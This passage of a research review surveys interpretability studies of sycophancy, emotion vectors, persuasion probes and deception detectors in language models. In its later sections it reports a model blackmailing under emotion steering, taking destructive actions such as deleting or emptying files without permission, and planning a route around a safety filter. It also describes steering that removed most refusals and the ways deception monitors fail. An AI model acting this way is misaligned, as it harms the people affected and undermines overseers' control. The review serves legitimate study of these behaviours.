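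The split between sycophantic and genuine agreement may have a simpler explanation. In these datasets, the two differ only in whether the statement the model agrees with is false. The model might therefore have a general direction for agreeing with the user and another for truth, but none specific to sycophancy.

Suppose the agreement and truth directions are at right angles and equally strong. With agreement as the first coordinate and truth as the second, genuine agreement is (1, 1) and sycophantic agreement is (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so their cosine is also 0 and they look unrelated. In early layers, before the model represents what is true, both would be (1, 0), with a cosine of 1. The measured cosines of 0.07 and 0.99 are close to these values of 0 and 1.

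This would also explain the steering results. If the user is wrong, adding (1, −1) makes the model more agreeable and less truthful, and both effects push it toward the user's false answer. If the user is right, the two effects roughly cancel, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

This explanation is untested, and Vennemeyer and colleagues say that how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty is an open question. Their results count against a single agreement direction that drives both true and false agreement, but they don't establish that models have a dedicated representation of caving in to the user. The finding that praise is separate doesn't depend on this point, since praise appeared with both true and false answers.

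### Tests on more realistic questions

The effects were smaller when Vennemeyer and colleagues used harder material: 2,451 questions on which people often hold false beliefs, some accompanied by a user's tentative guess. Before any steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. Steering with the sycophantic agreement direction lowered this by 4.5 percentage points or raised it by 2.9, and changed genuine agreement by at most 0.2 points. Steering with the praise direction changed either kind of agreement by at most 0.2 points.

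They also used conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. For these, they computed new directions from labelled replies. The sycophantic agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement direction. The two directions differed much less in how often they made the model change its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals respectively.

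The result for praise seems to conflict with the roses experiment, where amplifying a praise feature did remove a correction. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. A model can call a professor brilliant whatever answer it gives to 18 − 12, but it can't consistently congratulate someone on a new saying while telling them it's old. Sonnet's feature may also be broader than the praise direction, since it comes from a small dictionary, which sometimes combines things that larger ones split. The clamp was also strong, which may have contributed to the difference.

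Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as if it were one thing because a broad direction can change several behaviours at once. If the examples mix flattery with false agreement, the average difference between sycophantic and ordinary replies will give a direction that overlaps with both. Successful steering with that direction is therefore poor evidence that the behaviours are the same.

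### Three motives or three prompts?

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose that models have three modes of sycophancy, which correspond to reasons people agree with each other: out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They studied Gemma-2-9B-it in 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager who wants approval for a misleading report. For each mode, a fixed system prompt described a personality for the model to act out. A fourth prompt described a balanced, honest person as a baseline.

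Their main result is that the modes are easier to tell apart from the model's internal activations than from what it writes. They gave the replies to another language model, which guessed which of five prompts had produced each one (the fifth told the model to avoid sycophancy). It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Linear probes on the activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14, the earliest layer measured, onward.

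This comparison is weaker evidence for hidden motives than it sounds, because the judge and the probes had different information. The judge saw only the replies. The probes used activations from the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed a description of the personality and before it began its reply. The test situations were new, but the three personality descriptions were the same ones used in training. The probes therefore only had to distinguish three fixed pieces of text, and they would probably do just as well with three descriptions that had nothing to do with hidden motives.

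Jain and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote 80 scenarios without personality descriptions. New probes separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18, or 58 out of 60 scenarios (the other 20 were neutral). But each mode had its own kind of scenario, so a probe could succeed by detecting what the scenario was about. The warmth scenarios involved a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, the approval scenarios offered a reward such as a promotion, and the conflict scenarios contained a threat of anger or retaliation. A classifier that counts words might also do well, but Jain and colleagues report no such baseline for these scenarios.

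The best evidence for something more general comes from applying the original probes to the new scenarios. Their accuracy at layer 18 was initially 35%, about the same as guessing among three options. Jain and colleagues argue that the personality descriptions shift all the activations by a constant amount, which causes the probes to misclassify them. When they standardised the two sets of activations separately, accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22.

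The probes pick up something shared by the descriptions and the scenarios, but it could be subject matter. The approval-seeking description mentions recognition, belonging and opportunity, and the matching scenarios include offers of recognition, promotion and belonging. The conflict-avoiding description mentions backlash and confrontation, and the matching scenarios include threats of both. Jain and colleagues concede that regularities in the text may explain the separation. A stronger test would use many differently worded descriptions of each personality, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. It would also test all three personalities on the same scenarios and read the activations while the model replies.

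Even taken at face value, the three modes (warmth, conflict avoidance and approval-seeking) overlap a lot. The average shift from the baseline for warmth had a cosine of 0.87 with the shift for conflict avoidance and 0.75 with the shift for approval-seeking. Approval-seeking and conflict avoidance were the least similar pair, with a cosine of 0.63. About 40% of the variation lay along directions common to all three. This looks more like one general shift toward accommodating people, which differs somewhat by mode, than like three separate mechanisms.

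The causal evidence is mixed. Adding eight directions for approval-seeking to the baseline run reproduced 98% of that mode's effect. The corresponding figure for conflict avoidance was 40%, and it varied widely between situations. Removing the mode-specific directions from a sycophantic run caused less than 7% as much disruption as removing the whole layer's output.

The replies themselves may be more informative about flattery. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge rated flattery at 0.82 for the approval-seeking personality, 0.68 for the warm one and 0.52 for the conflict-avoiding one, compared with 0.14 for the baseline. All three personalities got the maximum score for failing to correct errors. So a model can flatter much less and still withhold corrections just as thoroughly, though here it was instructed to act that way.

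### Features for being spoken to

In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for a possible common cause of these behaviours. Training turns a model that continues text into one that replies to somebody. They call this quality of being directed at someone "addressivity", a term from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. They hypothesise that sycophancy arises because models learn both to recognise that they have someone to answer and to satisfy that person.

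They looked for addressivity features with three kinds of paired text:

- the same input in the model's own chat format or in an unfamiliar one
- the same input with an instruction to respond to the user or an instruction to continue the text
- the same opinion attributed to the user or to a third party, such as a friend

For each pair, they averaged every feature's activation over the model's output and picked the features with the largest differences in either direction. They then steered with one feature at a time and measured four kinds of sycophancy: dropping an answer or position under pressure, validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct advice, and accepting the user's framing of a problem.

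In Gemma-2-9B-IT, 58 of 60 comparisons changed significantly in the predicted direction, as did 54 of 60 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the versions of these models without conversational training, 0 of 32 and 4 of 32 did, respectively. Sun and colleagues conclude that conversational training strengthens the connection between addressivity and sycophancy.

The strongest feature in Gemma came from the pairs about responding and continuing. When a user challenged a correct answer, Gemma switched to a wrong one 75.5% of the time without steering and 85.1% with the feature amplified. The feature also affected replies to people whom online readers had judged at fault in a personal conflict. Without steering, Gemma validated these people's feelings 50 percentage points more often than human respondents did, and amplifying the feature raised the gap to 81 points. A different feature, associated with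 continuing text, reduced the gap to 41 points.

The main control is to steer random features at the same strength. For validation in Gemma, this left the gap at about 47 points, so that result looks reliable. In debates with Llama, amplifying one addressivity feature raised the average number of reversals from 1.44 to 1.63, but steering random features raised it from 0.94 to 1.82 in a smaller sample. The addressivity feature's effect could therefore come from general disruption.

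These results are compatible with separate directions for separate behaviours, because a feature early in the model's processing could encourage several kinds of sycophancy that later layers represent separately. Sun and colleagues give some evidence of such a chain. When they removed an addressivity feature, the activation of a later feature associated with sycophantic answers fell by 74% in Gemma and by 100% in Llama on the personal conflicts. On factual questions it fell by 98% in Llama but rose by 11% in Gemma, so the chain doesn't hold in every case.

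False agreement and emotional validation changed together with a single dictionary feature. Sun and colleagues didn't measure praise, so we can't tell from their study whether it would have changed too.

### Sycophancy features during reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which can increase or reduce sycophancy. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, gave six models questions in which the user or an authority, such as a Stanford professor, endorsed a wrong or unfavoured answer. Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. When Qwen-2.5-7B had first answered correctly and a supposed authority then suggested a wrong answer, the model adopted that answer 84% of the time without reasoning and 21% of the time with reasoning.

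Most of their evidence about the model's internals comes from the tuned lens, which estimates the model's preferred answer from a middle layer. These estimates shifted as the reasoning went on. They also used sparse autoencoders. For each of three open models, they searched the feature website Neuronpedia for "sycophantic", selected the top 50 features and tracked them through 100 equal segments of the reasoning.

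In samples where reasoning removed the sycophancy, the features' combined activation started high and fell sharply within the first half. Where sycophancy persisted or appeared during reasoning, the activation stayed high or rose. We'd expect this pattern if the features represent sycophancy, but some of their labels make that doubtful. Labels such as "people pleasing" and "insincerity or flattery" in Qwen fit well. Others fit less well, including "Democratic", "fans" and "tragic" in Llama, and uses of the word "follow" in Gemma. The published tables also contain only 33 distinct features for Llama, 29 for Qwen and 20 for Gemma.

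Feng and colleagues call this analysis illustrative and don't treat it as independent evidence. They report no comparison with randomly chosen features, so the decline might reflect some other difference between the two groups of samples. Adding the features together also hides the differences between them that matter here. Comparing the flattery feature with the people-pleasing feature to see whether one fades before the other would be more informative.

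### Apologising without giving in

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied cases where a user says that a correct answer doesn't seem right. They used linear probes on two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, to compare the residual stream, the attention heads in each layer (which bring in information from earlier tokens) and the blocks that then process each token separately.

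Probes on Gemma's residual stream distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples with up to 99.6% accuracy, but steering there barely changed how often Gemma abandoned correct answers (41.2%, compared with 40.7% before steering). Steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers reduced the rate to 34.4%. In Llama, steering attention heads reduced the rate from 51.7% to 25.0%, while steering them in random directions reduced it to 42.7%. On two other question sets, Gemma's rate fell by about 8 and 1 percentage points, and Llama's by about 5 and 7. On the set where Llama's rate fell by about 5 points, telling it to be truthful worked slightly better than steering.

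The heads with the most accurate probes attended especially to the user's objection and to the model's own apologetic opening. The steered replies suggest that the probes had learned to detect more than apologies, although the published example of a sycophantic reply begins with one and its non-sycophantic counterpart doesn't. In one case, the user has challenged Gemma's correct answer that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*. The steered model still tells the user that they are "absolutely correct to question me" and apologises, but then repeats the right answer. This is one of a few selected examples, so it shows that steering can remove the false agreement and leave the deferential manner, but not how often this happens.

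Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with a direction for truthfulness. Steering toward truthfulness made the model's answers more accurate but did little to stop it from abandoning correct ones. The average cosine between the two directions was −0.22. If sycophantic agreement were just an equal mixture of agreement and falsehood, as in the toy calculation above, the cosine would be about −0.71. False agreement therefore seems to involve more than falsehood plus a general readiness to agree, though the models, activations and tasks differ too much for a direct test.

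### How far praise, false agreement and warmth come apart

| Study | Method | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Clamping one sparse-autoencoder feature | Praise and a factual correction, on one prompt |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Difference-in-means directions | True agreement, false agreement and praise |
| Jain and colleagues | Probes and directions from personality prompts | Three styles of accommodating people |
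| Sun and colleagues | Steering with sparse-autoencoder features | False agreement, validation, indirectness and framing |
| Feng and colleagues | Tracking sparse-autoencoder features, plus the tuned lens | Adopting a suggested answer |
| Genadi and colleagues | Linear probes on attention heads and other components | Abandoning a correct answer |

Praise and false agreement are the most clearly separated behaviours, though the evidence comes almost entirely from difference-in-means directions. Both sparse-autoencoder studies that steered a model found a single feature that changed several behaviours together. A feature labelled "sycophantic praise" may therefore affect much more than praise, although neither study was designed to test the separation, so their results don't refute it. A detector built on such a feature could also miss a model that agrees with false claims in a neutral tone.

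The evidence is mixed on whether warmth is separate from false agreement. Sonnet has a separately labeled empathy feature, and Gemma could stay apologetic while holding to the facts. But emotional validation rose along with false agreement when Sun and colleagues amplified addressivity, and the warm personality in Jain and colleagues' experiment overlapped heavily with the other two. Warmth and false agreement probably share some causes without being the same thing. It is even less clear whether warmth is separate from praise, since none of these experiments steered one and measured the other.

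## Do models represent emotional appeals and pressure tactics?

Besides flattering people, scammers frighten, hurry and shame them, or pose as officials. Researchers have found that models internally represent several emotions these tactics exploit, including fear and guilt, and have trained a probe to tell emotional appeals from logical ones. But nobody appears to have tested a sparse-autoencoder feature for threats, guilt-tripping, false urgency or love-bombing (showering someone with affection to gain influence over them).

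### The tactics that scams use

In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) studied 102,054 reports that people submitted to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker between February 2024 and October 2025. They sort the scammers' tactics into nine techniques:

- authority: posing as an official, a lawyer or a boss
- credibility: inventing a believable story or identity
- fear and intimidation
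- urgency and scarcity
- phantom riches: promising large or easy gains
- liking: being friendly, charming or flattering
- social norms: exploiting kindness or a sense of obligation
- consistency: holding people to what they have already said or done
- social proof: claiming that many others are taking part

Scammers usually combine these techniques. A classifier found at least two in about 76% of the reports. Authority and fear each appeared in more than 70% of scams that impersonated the government or the legal system, but these scams rarely used liking, which would fit badly with a threat of arrest. Among 6,050 reports with usable loss figures, each additional technique was associated with a 26% higher expected loss (95% confidence interval 10% to 45%), after controlling for the type of scam and the length of the report. This correlation may not be causal, because a scammer who spends longer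 on a victim may both use more techniques and take more money.

Guilt has no category of its own here, but the social norms category covers part of it. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to guilt as making people feel they have done something wrong, which can include failing to act. Neither list includes secrecy, although it helps scammers. A victim who tells nobody about a payment won't hear from a relative or bank clerk that it looks like fraud.

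### An emotion, an attempt to cause it, and its effect

Ma and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who paid $500 in gift cards after a caller posing as the electricity company said the power would otherwise go off very soon. A model that reads about this call could represent the customer's fear and, separately, the caller's attempt to frighten the customer. "I was terrified they would cut off my power" describes fear without threatening anyone, while "Pay tonight or we cut off your power" is a threat that mentions no feelings.

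Another question is whether the emotion in a message changes what the model does. A model that pays a company's bills might pay a fake invoice because the email sounded desperate. Another model might recognise the desperation and the pressure but still follow the normal checks.

A manipulation detector needs a representation of the attempt to manipulate, because a feature for fear alone would also fire on thrillers, medical leaflets and victims' complaints.

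### Probes for persuasion

The most direct attempt to find representations of persuasive appeals used linear probes. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained one probe to predict whether a persuader succeeds, five to predict the other person's personality traits, and one to classify the persuader's appeals as logical, emotional or based on credibility.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 per class. The researchers ran these through Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, and trained the probes on its residual stream at layer 26. They then tested the probes on DailyPersuasion, a set of conversations written by GPT-4, and PersuasionForGood, a set in which one person asks another to donate to charity. For comparison, they prompted Llama and GPT-4.1 Nano with the same questions.

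Llama was a stand-in, chosen partly for convenience, and took no part in any of these conversations. The results therefore concern what a model represents when it reads persuasion written by others. Jaipersaud and colleagues expect the method to be most useful on the model that is doing the persuading, but they didn't test this.

The probe for success worked well once the outcome was visible in the text. On 186 DailyPersuasion conversations, half of them successful, it ranked every success above every failure by the second-to-last turn, around the point where the other party usually decides. On 401 charity conversations, it did best in the middle, where people tend to say whether they will donate. Asking Llama directly also worked best at roughly the same turns. In another test on DailyPersuasion, the probe classified 91% of individual replies and 95% of whole conversations correctly, but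 most of those conversations were successes, so a classifier that always guessed "persuaded" would also have scored well on whole conversations.

This probe may mostly detect agreeable language. In one charity conversation, its score fell sharply when the person declined to donate, then rose again when they said "Have a nice day!" On personality, the probes did best on extraversion, while asking Llama directly did best on conscientiousness.

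The probe for type of appeal matters most here, but the evidence for it is the weakest. People and models often disagree about which appeal a message makes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 and a human annotator scored only 0.33. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore report no accuracy for this probe. Instead, they average its probabilities for the three appeals over many conversations at each turn, and measure how far these averages are from GPT-4.1 Nano's:

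$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the two average probabilities for appeal $i$, and the distance is 0 when the averages are identical. On most turns, the probe was closer to GPT-4.1 Nano than Llama's own answers were.

But two classifiers can have identical averages and still label every conversation differently. Suppose GPT-4.1 Nano labels conversation A emotional and conversation B logical, and the probe labels them the other way around. Both averages are half emotional and half logical, so the distance is 0. There is little evidence from individual conversations. In one, the credibility score peaked at turns 11, 17 and 19, where the persuader appealed to credibility, but it was also moderately high before turn 10, when the persuader made no clear appeal to it.

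An emotional appeal is an attempt to make someone feel something, so this probe at least targets the right thing. But it doesn't separate fear from pity or affection, and its three categories don't distinguish honest appeals from dishonest ones.

Emotional and rational appeals are also hard to separate by their wording. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) had 12 models argue about subjects such as the death penalty, and counted words associated with thinking and with emotion. Prompts for emotional arguments produced more words for insight and certainty than prompts for rational ones, while the rational arguments contained more angry words. A probe trained on such text could learn cues that have little to do with emotion. Its training data would also include few examples of some pressure tactics. Human judges found social proof in 59% of 517 responses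 and authority in 46%, but scarcity in only 8%.

### How researchers build emotion vectors

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported directions for 171 emotion concepts in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call these directions emotion vectors and computed them from average activations on stories, not with a sparse autoencoder.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) replicated the method on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. A language model first writes short stories in which characters feel a given emotion, without naming the emotion. The replication used nine stories per emotion from each of two writer models, while the original study used 1,000 per emotion, according to the news site The Decoder. The researchers then run the stories through the model they are studying and average its activations over all tokens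 and stories, which gives a raw vector $\mathbf{u}_e$ for emotion $e$.

The raw vector also contains whatever is common to stories in general. To remove some of this, the researchers record activations on 40 neutral stories and find the directions $\mathbf{p}_1, \dots, \mathbf{p}_K$ that account for half of the variation among them. They then subtract the part of the raw vector that lies along those directions:

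$$\mathbf{v}_e = \mathbf{u}_e - (\mathbf{p}_1 \cdot \mathbf{u}_e)\,\mathbf{p}_1 - \dots - (\mathbf{p}_K \cdot \mathbf{u}_e)\,\mathbf{p}_K$$

As an invented example, suppose the raw vector for fear is (3, 4) and the neutral stories vary mainly along (1, 0), depending on how much dialogue they contain. The dot product of these vectors is 3, so removing the dialogue direction leaves an emotion vector of (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4).

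This step removes only what varies among neutral stories. A story about a frightened character usually contains something frightening, such as an intruder or a threatening letter, which neutral stories lack. The fear vector may therefore represent both the feeling and its cause, and the guilt vector may include accusations. Researchers can't use stories to separate an emotion from an attempt to produce it unless they vary the two independently.

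Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its later model Claude Mythos Preview notes that the emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character, whether the model's own persona, the user or someone in a story. So a high fear reading on a phishing email would indicate that fear is relevant, but not who is afraid or who is trying to frighten them.

The replication also gives a reason for caution about urgency, because an urgency vector may depend heavily on which model wrote the stories. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or activated they are), and urgency is largely a matter of arousal. In both small models, the main axis of variation among the emotion vectors matched human ratings of valence well, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second axis matched arousal much less well, with a correlation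 that peaked at 0.45 with stories written by Gemma and never exceeded 0.21 with stories written by Apertus.

### What happens when researchers amplify an emotion

Emotion vectors can change how a model treats people. According to The Decoder, amplifying the "desperate" vector made Claude use blackmail more often in a test scenario involving an affair, and amplifying "calm" made it less frequent. Moderate amplification of "angry" also increased blackmail, but with strong amplification the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Sofroniew and colleagues also linked positive vectors such as "loving", "happy" and "calm" to sycophancy, and found that suppressing them made the model harsher.

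There is some evidence that emotion vectors affect both threats and flattery. But the "desperate" vector describes the blackmailer's emotion rather than the fear that blackmail causes in the victim. The experiment tests whether an emotion changes the model's behaviour, but not whether the model represents the act of frightening someone.

It's also debatable how much this resembles being moved by an emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and that Claude's vectors change its output without doing this. For predicting blackmail, the effect on output may be all that matters. A bigger problem is that the researchers inserted the emotion vector directly. To test whether a desperate-sounding email has the same effect, they would need to check whether the email activates the vector and whether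 suppressing the vector removes the email's influence.

The same mood can also make models behave better in one setting and worse in another. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that amplifying "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, whereas calm had reduced blackmail in a different experiment. Amplifying frustration or paranoia made destructive actions less likely. Anthropic suspects that negative emotions lead the model to stop and think, and the model did deliberate more when steered that way. A monitor that treated negative emotion as a general warning sign would miss destructive actions linked to calmer states.

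Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, studied sycophancy with a different set of vectors. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 27 emotions, using texts that people had labelled with that emotion and neutral texts. They then found the two directions that best predicted the model's ratings of how pleasant (valence) and how intense (arousal) each emotion word is. Steering toward higher arousal increased sycophancy on three tests, and steering toward lower arousal reduced it. Steering along random directions had little effect.

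This seems inconsistent with the result for Claude, where "calm" was among the vectors linked to more sycophancy. Calm is pleasant but low in arousal, so pleasantness may matter more in Claude, or the models may differ.

Steering toward higher arousal cut refusals on a set of harmful requests from 87% to 5%, but this effect may also have little to do with a tendency to please. Sun, Yan and colleagues propose that it depends on where words lie in the valence-arousal space. Words typical of refusal, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a different part of that space from words like "sure", so steering could make the model more likely to open with "sure" and then comply.

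### Sparse-autoencoder features for emotions

Sparse autoencoders contain features for emotions. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used public dictionaries for seven Gemma and Llama models. They gave the models 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotions, and had them choose the implied emotion from six options. They then set individual features to zero and measured how much the score of the correct emotion fell.

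On average, about three features per layer accounted for much of the effect for each emotion. Fear depended on the fewest and strongest features, and removing them changed more correct answers than removing the features for any other emotion. Disgust was spread over more features, some of which it shared with anger.

These features may partly represent the answer the model is about to give, such as the word "fear", rather than the emotion itself. The researchers measured them on the last token of the prompt, just before the model named an emotion, and their effects were largest in the late layers. The texts were also personal accounts, so the task tests whether a model recognises someone's fear, not whether it recognises an attempt to cause fear.

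Features for guilt and secrecy appear in Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model had to delete files but lacked the tool to do so, and it decided to empty them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while it considered this. In another case, a safety filter blocked a setting the model had put in a script. Several secrecy features fired as the model planned a way around the filter, even though the model never wrote about hiding anything.

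Both cases concern the model's own conduct. The guilt and secrecy features might also respond when someone guilt-trips another person or a scammer asks a victim to keep a secret, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

The nearest representations for the six main tactics are therefore a mixed collection:

| Tactic | Nearest reported representation | Method | What it seems to represent |
|---|---|---|---|
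| Urgency | "Urgency" group of emotions in Claude Mythos Preview | Emotion vectors | A state of urgency |
| Authority | Credibility appeals, as read by Llama-3.2-3B | Linear probe | An attempt to persuade |
| Fear | Fear features in Gemma and Llama | Sparse autoencoder | A writer's fear |
| Guilt | "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" in Claude Mythos Preview | Sparse autoencoder | Guilt about an action |
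| Affection | "Getting close to someone for an ulterior motive" in Claude 3 Sonnet | Sparse autoencoder | An attempt to gain trust, judging by the label |
| Secrecy | Secrecy features in Claude Mythos Preview | Sparse autoencoder | Concealment |

Affection is the only one of the six with a sparse-autoencoder feature whose label describes a tactic rather than a feeling or a state. That label fits love-bombing better than the labels of Sonnet's empathy and praise features because it includes the hidden motive. But Templeton and colleagues published no test of the feature, and it might not activate on the affectionate messages themselves, which show no sign of a motive.

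## Do models separate manipulation from legitimate argument?

Nobody appears to have shown that models separate manipulation from legitimate argument. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature labeled "influence / manipulation", but the text that activates it most strongly is mostly about winning people over, whether fairly or unfairly. Researchers have tested related distinctions, such as true and false agreement or logical and emotional appeals. When they compare manipulative text with honest text, the two usually also differ in truth, tone or purpose, so a feature could distinguish them without representing manipulation.

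### What would count as separation

A model represents manipulation separately if something in its activations changes when influence goes from open to covert while the topic, the goal, the truth of the claims, the tone and the emotion stay the same. These need to stay fixed because they usually change together. A typical scam email is about money, comes from someone with bad aims, contains lies and sounds urgent, so a feature for any one of these would fire more on scam emails than on honest ones.

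The text still has to reveal whether the influence is covert, preferably before the message itself. For example, one version of a story might say that a financial adviser told her client about her commission, and another that she hid it. Both versions would then give an identical recommendation. If the activations on the recommendation differ systematically between versions, the model has carried the earlier information forward.

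A linear probe that detected this difference would show that the information is present in the activations. A sparse autoencoder feature with the same pattern would be stronger evidence that the model represents covert influence as a concept, because the autoencoder is trained without labels.

### Sonnet's features for influence and for argument

Templeton and colleagues published five short excerpts from the texts that most strongly activate the influence feature, 34M/21750411. One is a request for advice on how people working from home can stay on their boss's radar. Another describes people who have become good at getting into others' heads. A third is about saying anything to get into someone's good graces. The last two are film or television dialogue. One is a tip that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach, and the other is a suggestion to win back a bureau chief with another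 house party.

Only the second and third excerpts clearly describe manipulation. Staying visible to a boss is ordinary career advice, and cooking someone dinner is ordinary courtship. "Influence" is therefore a better label for the feature than "manipulation".

But even "influence" may be too broad. The common theme of these excerpts is gaining someone's favour, and nobody in them tries to change someone's mind with evidence, as a scientist or a lawyer might. The excerpts also discuss influence rather than trying to influence the reader, so it is unclear whether the feature would fire on a manipulative message. Five excerpts are too few to settle these questions, and Templeton and colleagues don't report comparing how the feature responds to manipulative and honest persuasion.

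Feature 34M/12576250 is labelled "text expressing an opinion, argument or stance on a topic", but the study's appendix lists it under "Deception and social manipulation", beside features for trickery and lying. A manipulative text usually argues for something, so a search for features about manipulation could easily turn this one up. Its placement doesn't mean that Sonnet treats argument as a kind of manipulation, because the researchers chose the headings.

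An honest newspaper editorial would have been a useful contrast in such a search. If its label is accurate, the argument feature would fire on both the editorial and a con man's pitch, so it couldn't separate them.

Sonnet might still represent covert influence by combining features. Its dictionaries include a feature for secrecy or discreetness, 1M/268551, whose top texts mention black-ops missions and someone who might have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym. Influence plus secrecy is close to what many philosophers mean by manipulation. However, the two can occur together without covert influence, for example when an official openly argues for funding a secret operation. A model that only added the two features would not represent whether the influence itself or something else is secret.

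### Related distinctions that researchers have tested

The separate directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement are encouraging, because the model's wording is much the same in both cases. But those two behaviours differ in whether the user's claim is true. A test of manipulation needs to hold truth fixed and vary the means of influence.

Jaipersaud and colleagues' probe for types of appeal doesn't separate fair appeals from unfair ones. A surgeon who cites her experience and a fraudster who invents a medical degree both appeal to credibility. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that future probes target deception and manipulation.

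*AgentDecept* (2026) covers falsification as well as concealment and equivocation, which can mislead people without a false statement. Researchers trained linear probes for all three on activations from GLM-4.7-Flash while it reread transcripts of AI agents at work. On transcripts from Google's Gemini, the falsification probe had a ranking score of 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing, and the combined detector for all three scored 0.943. With thresholds that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the falsification probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification, and the combined detector caught 35.9% of those that contained any of the three.

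Most of the positive examples involved falsification, so these figures are weak evidence about concealment and equivocation, which are closer to manipulation that uses true facts. The researchers also set the thresholds using neutral turns rather than honest attempts to persuade, which would have been a harder and more relevant comparison.

Many probes with "deception" in their name are similarly biased toward detecting falsehood, so they would miss a manipulator who says only true things. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reviews eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception, and finds that some of the deception probes were trained on what were effectively lie-detection labels.

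Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) showed in *Position* that lie detectors can also flag people who aren't deceiving anyone. They tested two deception probes that other researchers had built for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was trained on facts that the model completed under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-play in which a character had a reason to lie.

Gupta and colleagues wrote new examples that look like deception but aren't meant to fool anyone. In some, the model answered sarcastically or played "wrong answers only". In others, it played an actor rehearsing a student's excuse that a grandmother had needed urgent surgery. Both probes wrongly flagged between 87% and 100% of the examples in these categories.

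Other categories caused fewer errors. When the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, both probes flagged fewer than 36% of the replies. This is a little surprising, since a translated lie means the same as the original. One possible reason is that the researchers averaged the probe's score over the whole reply, and the published translation and paraphrase both end with an honest comment about the task, which would lower the average. When the model answered as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the replies and the other probe only 4%.

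Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two probes respond to falsehood, role-play or the subject of deception rather than to an intent to deceive. They caution that other probes and models may behave differently. A manipulation probe could easily have the same problem. If it is trained to distinguish manipulative conversations from everyday chat, it may also fire on an actor learning a con man's lines or on a course about resisting cults.

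In a game described in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes for deceptive instructions did not consistently score a model's actual lies higher than its honest replies. Labels that record whether a model was told to manipulate could cause the same problem, because the model might ignore the instruction or argue fairly anyway.

Another approach is to study models as the targets of persuasion. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traces the effect of persuasive text on multiple-choice answers to a few attention heads. In one head of a Llama 3 model, the four possible answers correspond to the corners of a tetrahedron. When persuasion succeeds, the head's activation jumps from the original answer's corner to the corner of the answer that the text promotes; otherwise it stays where it was. Because the corners represent which answer the model favours, an honest correction that changed the answer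 would presumably cause the same kind of jump as a trick. The jump alone therefore can't show whether the persuasion was fair.

### How style and topic can pass for manipulation

An experiment in *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) partly supports the common association of manipulation with emotion and honest argument with calm reasoning, but also shows why this association is a poor test for telling them apart. Five language models wrote hints for four quiz questions, using six kinds of prompts for misleading hints and one for truthful hints. This produced 120 attempts at manipulation and 20 truthful hints for comparison.

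Software that counts categories of words found that the manipulative hints were more emotional and less analytical than the truthful ones, and this held for all five models. Yet a psychologist who read the hints classified 82.5% of the manipulative attempts as logical arguments and only 17.5% as emotional appeals. All of GPT-4's attempts used logical argument. In one successful case, GPT-3.5 calmly explained that the abbreviation for a US soldier is "CI" because it stands for counterintelligence. (The right answer was "GI".)

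A false argument can look legitimate because it gives reasons. In one experiment, visitors to two events played a quiz with hints from Llama 2, and knew that some hints were misleading. They still chose the suggested wrong answer in 33% of the 1,373 cases where they saw a manipulative hint. A probe that had learned to associate manipulation with emotional language could also mistake a false argument for a legitimate one, and might flag an honest but moving appeal for famine relief.

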